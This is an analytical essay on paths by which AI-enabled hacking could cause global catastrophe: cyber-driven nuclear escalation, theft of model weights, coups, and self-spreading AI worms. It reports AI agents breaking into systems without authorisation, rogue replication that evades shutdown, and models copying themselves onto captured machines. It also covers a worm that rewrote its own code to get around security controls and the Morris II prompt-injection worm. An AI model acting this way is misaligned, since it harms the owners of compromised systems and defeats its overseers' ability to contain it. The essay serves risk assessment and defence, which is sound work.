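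A government that finds malware in its networks could mistake spying for an attack. Working out what the malware does takes time, and leaders may have to decide how to respond before the analysts finish. Even if the malware can only copy files, the flaw that let it in could also let in something worse. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) warns that network operators often cannot tell whether an intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing an attack.

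Malware could also spread further than its makers intended. Every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and the United States uses some of the same warning and communication systems for both. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) warned that non-nuclear weapons were increasingly able to threaten such shared systems. An attack meant only to win a conventional battle could therefore look like an attempt to disarm the other side.

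A government could also blame the wrong country for a hack. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, a White House official at the time, the government assumed that Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Hacking-capable AI probably makes all three mistakes more likely, because it lets more people break into well-defended networks and because an agent may enter networks its operator never sent it to. Acton wants senior officials to approve any operation that might cause escalation, and the president to decide on any that would affect another country's nuclear systems. Those rules would not restrain teenagers with a capable model, or an agent that entered a military network without being told to.

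The weakest step in the argument is the one from a cyberattack to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Sceptics argue that a hacker could not disarm a nuclear power, so its leaders would have no reason to rush to launch. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stressed how hard it is to get remote access to nuclear command systems and control them covertly. Arsenals also have a lot of redundancy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that a single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed one submarine would have gained very little.

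Acton agrees with much of this. He calls a cyberweapon that could permanently shut down a rival's nuclear command "fanciful" and thinks an attacker could hope for a delay at most. But he argues that even unfounded fear can cause escalation. A government that doubts it would notice a skilled attack may suspect one without any evidence, or blame hackers for an ordinary breakdown. It may also take precautions in peacetime that make an accident more likely, such as removing the electronic locks on its weapons or letting junior officers launch them.

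*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested how people react to this fear in a wargame with 580 players. It found that uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities gave players no immediate incentive to strike first. This counts against the simplest version of Acton's argument, but it can't show what a frightened president would do, because the players knew that no real missiles were coming. The answer may also differ between countries. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, published in March 2026, argues that highly centralised command networks can encourage deliberate escalation, while complex and entangled ones make accidental escalation more likely.

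Even a decision to use nuclear weapons might not cause ten million deaths. Acton thinks a state that feared losing its arsenal would be more likely to use a few weapons to terrify its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike. A global catastrophe would probably require the other side to retaliate and the exchange to grow. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer counted nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons ready to launch within minutes, so this could happen quickly.

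### Stealing a dangerous model

An AI model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues describe the weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, which a thief benefits from without paying for them.

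The route to catastrophe starts when someone breaks into an AI company and copies a model's weights. The thief then removes the safeguards and uses the model for something the developer would have blocked, such as planning a biological attack.

The break-in looks feasible, at least for a state. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the RAND study by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, lists 38 distinct methods of attack. The study grades defences on a five-level scale. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, level 1 roughly means stopping amateurs, level 3 means stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made its priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3, with some of the most advanced starting on level 4, but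 companies don't publish this information. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes to turn level 5 into a standard that companies could adopt.

The argument that a thief would use the model to cause a catastrophe is much weaker. A state that can defeat good security probably wants the model for its own economy, army and spies, and has little to gain from killing millions of people indiscriminately. But stolen weights could leak to others, as EternalBlue did, and a developer can't patch a copy it doesn't control.

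The main objection is that theft is unnecessary. *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the leading Chinese models known to the public are open-weight, so anyone who wants a model without safeguards can download one. The reply is that a stolen model would be better than those available for download. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, observes in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and expects them to withhold the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, for longer.

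Theft therefore gives the thief a head start. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that hacking ability like that of Claude Mythos will spread to competitors and eventually to open models. If that takes six months, a theft brings the danger forward by six months, which matters only if defenders would have used those months well. This objection to treating theft as a major danger is weakest when the stolen model is far ahead of anything its developer's rivals have.

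A hacker could also steal dangerous biological data, such as unpublished research on what makes a virus spread more easily. Here too the last step, making the weapon, is the hardest, because it also takes a laboratory and people who know how to work in one. Steinhardt's inquiries in 2023 suggested that bioweapons were harder to make than expected. But a laboratory can't take back stolen knowledge, even after it fixes the flaw that let the hacker in.

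### An AI that keeps itself running

The thief could be the model itself. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses the term *rogue replication* for AI systems that can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of people, and can avoid being shut down. METR treats this as one of two developments that could precede an AI takeover. The other is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster.

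An agent on this route first gets a copy of its weights out of its developer's control. It then obtains computers by hacking them or by renting them with money it has earned or stolen. It has to keep them while companies and police try to take them away, and then grow until it can do serious harm. Researchers have made the most experimental progress on the copying step.

The number of machines an agent needs depends on what it is trying to do. One copy of a large model might need only a single powerful server. Steinhardt's figures showed that thousands of copies would run far more easily on a data centre's chips than on hijacked home computers, so renting is a more efficient way to grow than infecting laptops. Renting also attracts less suspicion, since a cloud company has no obvious reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

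METR thought that keeping the computers was too hard for the agents of late 2025. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, had a *time horizon* of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model completes half of the tasks that would take a human expert that long. Using deliberately aggressive assumptions about OpenAI's progress, METR projected a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It considered anything below 20 hours too short for catastrophic risk by this route.

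METR also thought real conditions were much harder than its tests. Agents that could solve difficult programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. A rogue agent would have to do something far more complicated while fraud investigators and police tried to catch it, and a single bad mistake could give it away.

This objection was serious in 2025, but it was mostly about timing. METR had measured the time horizon doubling every four to seven months, and three doublings would take it from 2 hours 42 minutes to more than 20 hours. The forecast covered only about six months and assumed no sudden acceleration. Three months after that period ended, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so one part of METR's doubt, whether AI could acquire computers, looks out of date.

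Maintaining and defending them is still the weakest step in the argument. The agents at Hugging Face did not have to pay for servers month after month or replace the ones they lost. A long campaign might also go badly for a rogue AI, because governments could restrict the sale of new AI chips while its existing ones became obsolete. But defenders would face the difficulties of removal that Dubber and Lazar describe, and they might not start trying for a long time if the agent did nothing conspicuous.

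Even if a few thousand copies survived, earned money and stayed hidden, they would be a crime problem rather than a catastrophe. They would have to attack something, or take another of these routes, to cause ten million deaths.

### Taking control of a state

Coups normally require many people to cooperate, and soldiers in established democracies rarely do. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, because if machines replaced soldiers, whoever controlled the machines could seize power without persuading anyone. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies the most likely to try this, and most of the scenarios in its report involve people misusing authority they already have. A group could also use hacking to take command of forces that are supposed to obey someone else.

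That route starts with armed forces that have deployed autonomous weapons widely. A small group then gains hacking AI far better than anyone else's and breaks into many of the weapons at once. The group disables some and takes control of the others, and the remaining forces fail to stop it. The first step is the least plausible at present. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup, although it expected competition between states to push armies in that direction.

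Forethought gives two reasons why plotters might be able to hack many different military systems at once. A group with much better AI than the defenders might find flaws in many systems at the same time. The systems might also share flaws, because one company's AI could design most of them in a hurry and reuse the same software. The plotters would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

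Both replies depend on defenders having worse AI or using it too late. If several companies and government agencies had equally good models, they could look for the same flaws first. So Forethought recommends using the best hacking AI to secure critical systems before deploying autonomous weapons widely, and buying military AI from more than one provider.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues the opposite: as hacking ability spreads, a smaller group will be able to disrupt strategically valuable systems at a critical moment, and may not need overwhelming force to take power. But the spread of hacking AI would also help rival groups and loyal officials. A coup requires control of the government, and hacking AI would probably make a government easier to disrupt but not much easier to control.

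Hacking could also help plotters stage a coup without robots. Plotters often win by making success look inevitable, so that nobody resists. Forethought suggests that they could break into military communications, or into an AI adviser that most officers use, and tell everyone that the army already supports them. Or a head of state could stage a cyberattack on infrastructure, blame a foreign power and claim emergency powers. These plans need less new technology than a hacked robot army, but they still fail if enough officers check the story or refuse to take part.

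A successful coup might kill few people, so whether it counts as a global catastrophe depends mostly on how long the new regime lasts and how far its power reaches. Forethought argues that a ruler who had replaced soldiers and officials with loyal AI could stay in power indefinitely. It also suggests that very rapid AI progress could give one country dominance over all the others, so that whoever seized that country would effectively control the world. Such dominance is a much stronger assumption than any the coup itself requires. Without it, the result would be a dictatorship in one country, which would be a disaster for the people living there, but other governments would still be free to oppose it.

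## Can AI build and run malware that spreads by itself?

All three views assume that AI can take over a great many computers or get into a few very well-defended ones. Researchers have begun to test this directly for self-spreading malware, and the results depend on the kind of worm.

An attacker could use AI to build a worm in two ways. They could have a very capable model write one exploit as powerful as EternalBlue and put it in a worm like those of 2017, which would need no AI once released. Or they could build an adaptive worm, which gets into each machine through whatever ordinary weakness it finds, such as an old flaw or a password nobody changed.

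An attacker probably needs one of the best models in the world to develop a single strong exploit, but needs it only once, before the attack begins. An adaptive worm can use a much weaker model, though that model has to keep working on stolen hardware with nobody to correct it.

### One very strong exploit

Halstead and Righetti use the term *elite exploit* for an exploit that needs no action by the victim, gives high-level remote control and works on more than ten million systems. A worm that needs people to click on something spreads slowly, which gives defenders time to warn people. A worm without high-level control may be unable to reach a victim's backups. Halstead and Righetti argue that making an elite exploit is harder than all the other work on a destructive worm combined.

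Their best evidence is the Shadow Brokers leak, which they treat as a natural experiment. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009 in Johansmeyer's data, and both appeared within eleven weeks of the leaked exploit EternalBlue going online. EternalRocks came out in the same period. No comparable worm appeared in the years when nobody leaked such an exploit. This suggests that the lack of an exploit had been holding would-be attackers back.

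A second possible explanation for the use of a leaked exploit is that Russia and North Korea already had exploits of this quality but didn't want to use them in a worm, because an exploit loses most of its value once defenders notice it. EternalBlue was public and Microsoft had patched the flaw, so they could use it without giving up an exploit of their own. Halstead and Righetti are unsure which explanation is right, though they think Russia could probably make elite exploits by itself and North Korea probably could not. AI matters in either case, because a state that can't make such exploits would gain the ability, and a state that hoards them could risk losing a few.

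Prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Software companies pay $100,000 to $1 million to anyone who reports a way to take full control of one kind of device without the user clicking anything. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one, and one broker's highest advertised price has risen from $3 million in 2019 to $7 million. Survey respondents estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers work alone. Halstead and Righetti argue that if hackers like these could make elite exploits, so many would be for sale that the price would collapse.

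Exploits like EternalBlue appear to sell for much more than they cost to develop. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost $182,000 to $910,000, assuming that one to five analysts spent a year on it. A similar exploit might now sell for around $10 million. The cost estimate leaves out failed projects, which could be most of them. Still, a gap that large suggests a shortage of people who can do the work, which a capable AI model would relieve.

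The work has also become harder since 2017. EternalBlue by itself gave an attacker complete control of a machine, but software makers have since isolated programs from one another, so taking over one program usually gives an attacker little access to the rest of the machine. Matching EternalBlue today would probably take a chain of three or four exploits, each of which has to work. The malware and exploits for Stuxnet, which also used a chain, cost an estimated $3 million to $20 million in 2005 dollars.

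Halstead and Righetti also looked for elite exploits among the zero-days that Google has recorded attackers using. Their preliminary analysis, run with an AI model, found about four between 2020 and 2024 and about five in 2025 alone. The United States and its allies made some of them, and companies that sell spyware to governments made others. But one came from an independent researcher who has won several hacking competitions, so an exceptional person can build such an exploit without a state. The count covers only exploits that somebody caught, and about nine cases are too few to show whether AI contributed to the jump in 2025.

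### The rest of the worm

Anyone could download EternalBlue after it leaked, but states made both of the worms that did serious damage. Halstead and Righetti think some hobbyists and criminals would have been glad to use it this way too, so the leak should have produced many destructive worms if the exploit were the only obstacle.

Some of the remaining parts were cheap. Ransomware payloads like WannaCry's now sell for about $1,000, and the other software was free. The rest was skilled labour. The North Korean team had been working on WannaCry for at least three months, and the code was still full of errors when the worm got out. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the total effort took between three months and about two years of one person's time. A single professional could have written WannaCry if the low estimate is right, but probably not if the high one is.

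It is hard to tell whether other hackers lacked the skill or just ran out of time, since a worm built on EternalBlue would have been effective for only about three months before most owners installed the patch. Halstead and Righetti guess that a team of ten experienced hackers has a 6% chance of making an elite exploit within a year, and a 33% chance of doing everything else if given the exploit. By these estimates, making the exploit is the bigger obstacle, but most teams would still fail at the rest of the work.

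If AI removes the bigger obstacle, writing an exploit, it will probably also remove the smaller one, writing the code that spreads it. Both are programming tasks, so Halstead and Righetti expect a model that is good at the first to be good at the second. The evidence from 2017 is about what people could do without such a model.

### What the strongest models can write

Models have improved very quickly at writing exploits. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to a limited group of organisations for defensive work. According to *Claude Mythos* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's safety report, Mythos produced 181 working exploits in a test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs code embedded in web pages, and the company's earlier Opus model produced two. The Next Web (2026) reported that Mythos could write exploits quickly and cheaply enough to make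 offensive operations possible for people who now lack the resources.

None of the 181 would count as an elite exploit on that evidence alone. Each one requires the victim to open a web page, which Halstead and Righetti's definition rules out, and an attacker who takes over this part of a browser usually needs further exploits to control the whole computer. The result is strong evidence that Mythos could make one of the exploits that an attacker would need to chain together.

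Mythos also discovered a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used mostly on servers, and wrote a working exploit for it without help. The exploit gave complete control of a machine over the network, with no password. It came closer to the definition of an elite exploit, but it may not work on enough systems, since the definition requires more than ten million.

There also seem to be plenty of flaws to start from. Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* reports that Mythos had uncovered more than 10,000. The internet company Cloudflare accounted for 2,000, and it considered 400 of those high-risk or critical. Few of these flaws are likely to be as useful to a worm as the one behind EternalBlue, but a model that finds so many has many chances to find one that is.

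Mythos could also link the stages of an attack. According to the technology site Yaabot, it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed its abilities in a separate evaluation. Five months later, OpenAI's Astra went further and reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. That level doesn't require an exploit to work without the victim clicking anything, or to work on ten million machines, so a model could reach it and still be unable to write an elite exploit. It would be surprising, though, if a model that can write zero-day exploits unaided could never write an elite one.

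Halstead and Righetti set a threshold that depends on people's access to AI models as well as the models' abilities. AI reaches it when a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, can use AI to make an elite exploit. When they wrote, they did not think AI had reached the threshold, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. They found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as good as Mythos would reach it. Before Mythos appeared, they had asked experts and forecasters when AI would reach the threshold. They now think the median answers, 2031 and 2029 respectively, are too late.

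An attacker taking this route therefore has to get past a company's safeguards, steal a model or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Once the exploit exists, cutting off the attacker's account does not affect the worm.

### A worm that picks its own way in

Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a very damaging worm might not need an elite exploit. It could, for example, combine many weaker ones or change its methods as it spread, but they left such worms out of their estimates. In June 2026, Jonas Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, showed in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that such a worm can work, at least in a laboratory.

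The worm used a modest open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU) of a kind that many companies own. The team didn't retrain it. Small models hack poorly on their own because they lose track of passwords they have found and repeat attacks that have already failed. The team compensated with software that divided the work into stages and gave the model the information it needed at each one. They have withheld the details that would help someone copy the design.

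The team released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, a mix of Linux computers, Windows computers and simulated household and office devices. They had given every machine at least one weakness. Some were published flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, and others were mistakes such as default passwords. The worm started on one machine with no information about the rest and ran for seven days without human help. The team repeated this 15 times.

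On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. In two runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning a copy seven steps removed from the original. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the network's 33. The paper gives the share as 73.8%, but that is 23.1 as a percentage of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified.

| Stage | Success rate | What usually went wrong |
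|---|---|---|
| Identifying the weakness | 82% of attempts | The model imagined a flaw that wasn't there, or fixed on a harmless program |
| Taking full control | 44% of attempts | The model chose a suitable attack but wrote faulty code |
| Starting a new copy | 88% of the machines it controlled | Missing software, or restrictions on the machine |

The worm had a higher success rate across the network than on a single attempt because its copies kept trying. Three independent attempts with a 44% chance each would succeed at least once 82% of the time. But the worm failed to compromise about ten machines during the whole week, so some must have been much harder targets than others. Faulty code caused two-thirds of the failures at the second stage, and newer models are less likely to write it.

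Patching would be less effective against a worm like this than it was against WannaCry, because closing one flaw doesn't help much if the worm can find another on the same machine. Guan and colleagues also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the public information about these flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A patch would have stopped those attacks, but many owners are slow to install patches, as they were in 2017. An adaptive worm could begin using a new flaw within days of its announcement.

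The experiment was easier than a real attack in some important ways. Every machine was vulnerable, whereas a real worm would have to find the vulnerable ones among many that aren't. None of the machines ran security software to detect or block an intruder, and nobody was trying to stop the worm. More than half of its attempts to take control failed, and on a monitored network each failure is a chance for someone to notice. Trevor Horwitz, security chief at the company TrustNet, said in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that real networks are messy and inconsistent, which makes it harder for a worm to spread.

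The researchers also supplied the model's computing power from their own pool of GPUs so that they could run several experiments at once. They tested separately whether the worm could install its model on a captured machine with a GPU, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. A worm that had to run on stolen hardware would probably have spread more slowly.

The team limited the worm in other ways. They gave it no means of hiding, and its model was already old when they published. The worm could use only previously described weaknesses, so it is a poor guide to what a worm with a model as good as Mythos could do. It rewrote parts of its own code a few times to get around security controls, though nobody had told it to improve itself.

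The experiment shows that a weak model can run a worm, but not that AI can build one, because people designed this worm and wrote the tools it used to copy itself. The model kept making mistakes when it had to copy the worm without those tools.

### Copying the model

An adaptive worm that doesn't rely on a company's servers has to carry its model with it, or at least install the model on some of the machines it captures. Several groups have tested this ability separately.

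The earliest well-known tests came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems built on two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves, in 50% of trials with Meta's model and 90% with Alibaba's. The systems did not have to break into anything to do this. Guan and colleagues point out that such tests show that self-replication is an emerging ability, but not that a model can spread through a network of different machines by hacking them.

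In May 2026, Palisade Research also tested hacking in the study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which required models to break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. Qwen 3.6-27B, a small model from Alibaba, succeeded in 33%, while an older Alibaba model more than four times its size succeeded in between 6% and 19%. The small model's higher success rate matters because smaller models can run on far more of the machines a worm might capture.

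Palisade's targets were easy to hack. The researchers told the models to replicate, gave them suitable tools and pointed them at deliberately vulnerable systems, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such environments to "soft jelly" and thought even moderate monitoring would make the results much less frightening.

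A worm might not need GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026) bought 15 unbranded television boxes and ran one model across all of them, with each box handling a small part of the calculation. They describe the test in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report that Anthropic published in October. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that the boxes cost $55 each and that the model had 26 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a paragraph of 100 tokens would take more than four minutes. The test shows that the hardware is sufficient, but Zhou and Freeman set it up by hand, so it doesn't show that a worm could do the same.

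They then tested whether models could get a model running on unfamiliar equipment, which is tedious even for people because every device needs different software. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. When each generation left notes for the next about what had gone wrong, the success rate for this step rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Setup could take more than a day, so a worm of this type would spread slowly.

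The small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do all the steps in order. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence, spreading a model to all eight devices on a test network in four of five trials and to seven devices in the fifth.

The main weakness of this result, according to Centrum.cz, is that the devices were simulations with an entry point that required no password, so GLM-5.2 did not have to defeat any real security. Anthropic has not shown a model spreading by itself among ordinary home devices. GLM-5.2 also installed a different model, which had only 8 billion parameters and might not have been able to keep spreading without GLM-5.2.

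Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small models that spread by themselves may be possible soon afterwards. The Palisade comparison makes that rate of improvement plausible. But the forecast is based on a test in which the targets were already open to intrusion, and a worm would also have to break into machines that are not. That difference might be minor for many household devices, because they are so badly protected, but it would be much larger on a well-run company network.

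### Worms that spread through AI assistants

Morris II and ClawWorm are a different kind of worm. They infect AI assistants and spread from one to another, rather than using AI to hack computers. Morris II, by Cohen and colleagues, is a piece of text that an AI email assistant mistakes for an instruction. The assistant copies the text into the messages it sends, and the assistants that receive them do the same. Such a worm needs no flaw in the operating system and no model of its own. However, it can reach only people whose assistants read and send messages for them, and it can misuse only the access those people have granted. It is therefore poorly suited to erasing the contents of millions of computers, though it becomes more dangerous as people give their assistants more control.

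### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nobody has publicly reported an adaptive worm spreading outside a laboratory. But AI has done most of the work in real attacks, and these show better than any experiment how models perform against networks that were not deliberately weakened.

The first large case was the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which the attackers tricked Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, into doing most of the work. It explored the targets' networks, wrote exploits, collected passwords and extracted data, according to Guan and colleagues. AI Magazine (2026) stresses that Claude did this itself rather than just advising the hackers. An adaptive worm has to do nearly all the same things, but people supervised this operation, and the model ran on Anthropic's servers, where the company could find it and shut it off.

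In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported more cases of misuse of its models, covering December 2025 to August 2026. According to CyberScoop, they include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates. If undergraduates can use AI to produce exploits in quantity, the argument from prices may not hold for much longer, although being able to produce many exploits doesn't mean they can produce an elite one.

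Anthropic thinks the attention to exploits is somewhat misplaced. It sees a greater risk in AI making attackers faster at every stage of an operation and letting them attack more targets with fewer people. An earlier Anthropic study covered 832 accounts that the company had banned over one year for malicious hacking, so this view is based on more than a few famous cases. But the study includes only attackers who were caught using Anthropic's models, so it would leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

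Most of these attackers wanted information or money, and a worm that spreads uncontrollably is a bad way to get either. The absence of adaptive worms in the wild is therefore only weak evidence that nobody could make one. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, found Anthropic's results on household devices unsurprising, but he told AFP that people using AI to improve their hacking are currently a bigger threat than AI acting alone (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets*, 2026).

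Models have also broken into real systems when nobody intended them to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. The models included Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed.

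These incidents answer part of O'Reilly's objection, since the victims were real organisations. They don't show whether a model could carry out further break-ins from each machine it captured while people tried to remove it. Break-ins can also go unnoticed for a long time. The fourth case came to light about seven months after it happened, at a company that had records of everything the model did.

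### Tests that would settle the question

The two routes need different tests. To test for the single strong exploit, a laboratory or a government institute could give a model without safeguards the current, fully patched versions of several widely used programs and see whether it can produce an exploit that meets every part of Halstead and Righetti's definition. The testers could report the flaws to the software's makers and publish only whether the model succeeded. Halstead and Righetti's threshold also requires a trial with people, since a model that succeeds when used by its developer's best researchers might not help an ordinary hacker very much.

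If the best models repeatedly failed, that would be good evidence that the bottleneck still exists. Success would mean that safeguards and restricted access were the main things preventing a moderately skilled attacker from obtaining another exploit like EternalBlue.

For the adaptive worm, researchers could repeat the Toronto experiment on a more realistic network. Most machines would have no planted weakness, all would run ordinary security software, and a team of defenders would try to remove the worm. The worm would have to run its model entirely on machines it had captured. Researchers would measure how many others each infected machine infects, on average, before the defenders clean it. The outbreak grows if that average is above one and dies out if it is below one, however sophisticated the individual attacks are.

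The answer would depend on the network. A worm that dies out in a bank's network might spread widely among television boxes that never get security updates, so the test would need to cover both kinds of network. It would also need to be repeated with each new generation of small models. Guan and colleagues plan to publish their test network but not the worm, which vetted researchers will have to request.

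## How far could a worm spread, and what would it cost?

How far a worm gets depends on how fast it spreads, how many machines it can infect and how soon people start removing it. Researchers model its spread with equations developed for infectious diseases.

### The shape of an outbreak

Let I be the number of infected machines, and r the rate at which each one infects others. At the start almost every vulnerable machine is still clean, so new infections are proportional to I:

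dI/dt = rI

This is exponential growth. The number of infections doubles at a fixed interval, the *doubling time*, which equals 0.69/r.

Growth slows as the worm runs into machines it has already infected. If N machines are vulnerable in total, only a fraction 1 − I/N of them are still clean, and the equation becomes:

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/N)

The solution is an S-shaped *logistic curve*. It looks exponential at first, is steepest when half the machines are infected, and then flattens out. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the curve matched the Code Red worm of 2001 and the early part of the Slammer outbreak in 2003.

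WannaCry makes a good worked example. Halstead and Righetti estimate that it was doubling about every 1.2 hours before the kill switch stopped it, and that about 400 million computers ran a version of Windows it could attack. Suppose there had been no kill switch and no patch. The time for a logistic curve to reach half of N, starting from I₀ infections, is

t = doubling time × log₂(N/I₀ − 1)

With 230,000 infections at the start, N/I₀ is about 1,739, and its base-2 logarithm is about 10.8. The worm would therefore have infected half of the 400 million machines after 10.8 doubling times, or about 13 hours, and 90% after about 17 hours.

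The size of the pool hardly affects the timing, since twice as many vulnerable machines would add only one doubling, or 72 minutes. The doubling time matters much more, and it is the least certain number in the calculation. WannaCry infected 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours. If it started from a single machine, it doubled about 18 times, or once every 24 minutes. A steady doubling time of 72 minutes would fit only if the attackers had started with about 4,000 infected machines. Otherwise the worm must have been slowing down. At 24 minutes per doubling, it would have reached half the pool in a little over four hours.

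The equation also assumes that every machine can reach every other, which makes spreading look easier than it is. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, consider this assumption reasonable inside one office network but not across the internet, where a few machines have very many connections and most have few. They released WannaCry 15 times, with different settings, on an isolated network of 51 virtual machines running a vulnerable version of Windows. It never infected more than ten of them, possibly because some were immune despite running that version. So 13 hours is only a rough estimate of how fast a worst case would spread, and the worm probably could not have reached some of the 400 million machines.

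### When an outbreak dies out

People also fight back, by disconnecting infected machines, cleaning them and installing patches. To include this, let β be the rate at which an infected machine infects others when everything around it is vulnerable, and μ the rate at which people remove infected machines. An infected machine then stays active for 1/μ hours on average. Let R be the number of machines that are immune, either because their owners patched them in advance or because somebody has since cleaned them:

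dI/dt = βI(1 − (I + R)/N) − μI

dR/dt = μI

At the start of an outbreak, the average number of machines that each infected machine goes on to infect is

R₀ = (β/μ)(1 − R/N)

If R₀ is below one, the outbreak dies out. Defenders can lower R₀ by removing infected machines faster, which raises μ, or by patching more machines beforehand, which raises R.

A worm as fast as WannaCry would be hard to stop either by removing infections or by making machines immune. If infections doubled every 1.2 hours while hardly anyone was removing them, each infected machine was infecting about 0.58 others per hour (β). To stop such a worm when no machines were immune, defenders would have to remove each infection within 1.7 hours on average. If they took a day, each infected machine would infect about 14 others in a population with no immunity (R₀), and the outbreak would die out only if 93% of machines were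 already immune.

Chernikova and colleagues added a dormant stage to the model because WannaCry paused for irregular periods between attacks. Their version fitted 14 of the 15 laboratory outbreaks better than three older models did. The dormant stage does not change R₀, because an infected machine resumes spreading the worm when the pause ends. Pausing helps a worm survive only if it also makes infected machines harder to find.

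When some machines on a network have many more connections than others, whether a worm keeps spreading also depends on how the machines are linked. Highly connected machines help keep an outbreak going, so protecting or disconnecting a few of them can do more to contain it than patching many ordinary ones.

### Fast worms and versatile ones

Worms have spread at very different speeds. The last column of the table shows how quickly, on average, defenders would have to remove each infected machine to stop the growth if no machine were immune.

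| Worm | Doubling time | Time to remove each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | 53 minutes |
| WannaCry, 2017 | about 1.2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Toronto adaptive worm, 2026 | very roughly 38 hours | 55 hours |

Slammer spread so fast because it was tiny and didn't wait for replies. Each copy tried about 4,000 random internet addresses a second. With at least 75,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, a copy would find one about every 14 seconds, so the number of infected machines would double roughly every ten seconds. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. After about three minutes, the worm's growth slowed because its own traffic had clogged so much of the internet.

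Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm this fast. Their measurements also suggest that the 1.2-hour figure is too slow for a version of WannaCry that used an unpatched flaw, because more vulnerable machines would have been online and each address the worm tried at random would have been more likely to reach one.

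The Toronto worm's doubling time of about 38 hours comes from its average of 20.4 new machines in seven days, since growing from one infected machine to 21.4 takes about 4.4 doublings. This conversion is crude because it assumes exponential growth. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes the growth as linear at first, and the worm slowed further as it ran out of easy targets. The worm also had the use of the researchers' computing power, though a better model would probably work faster.

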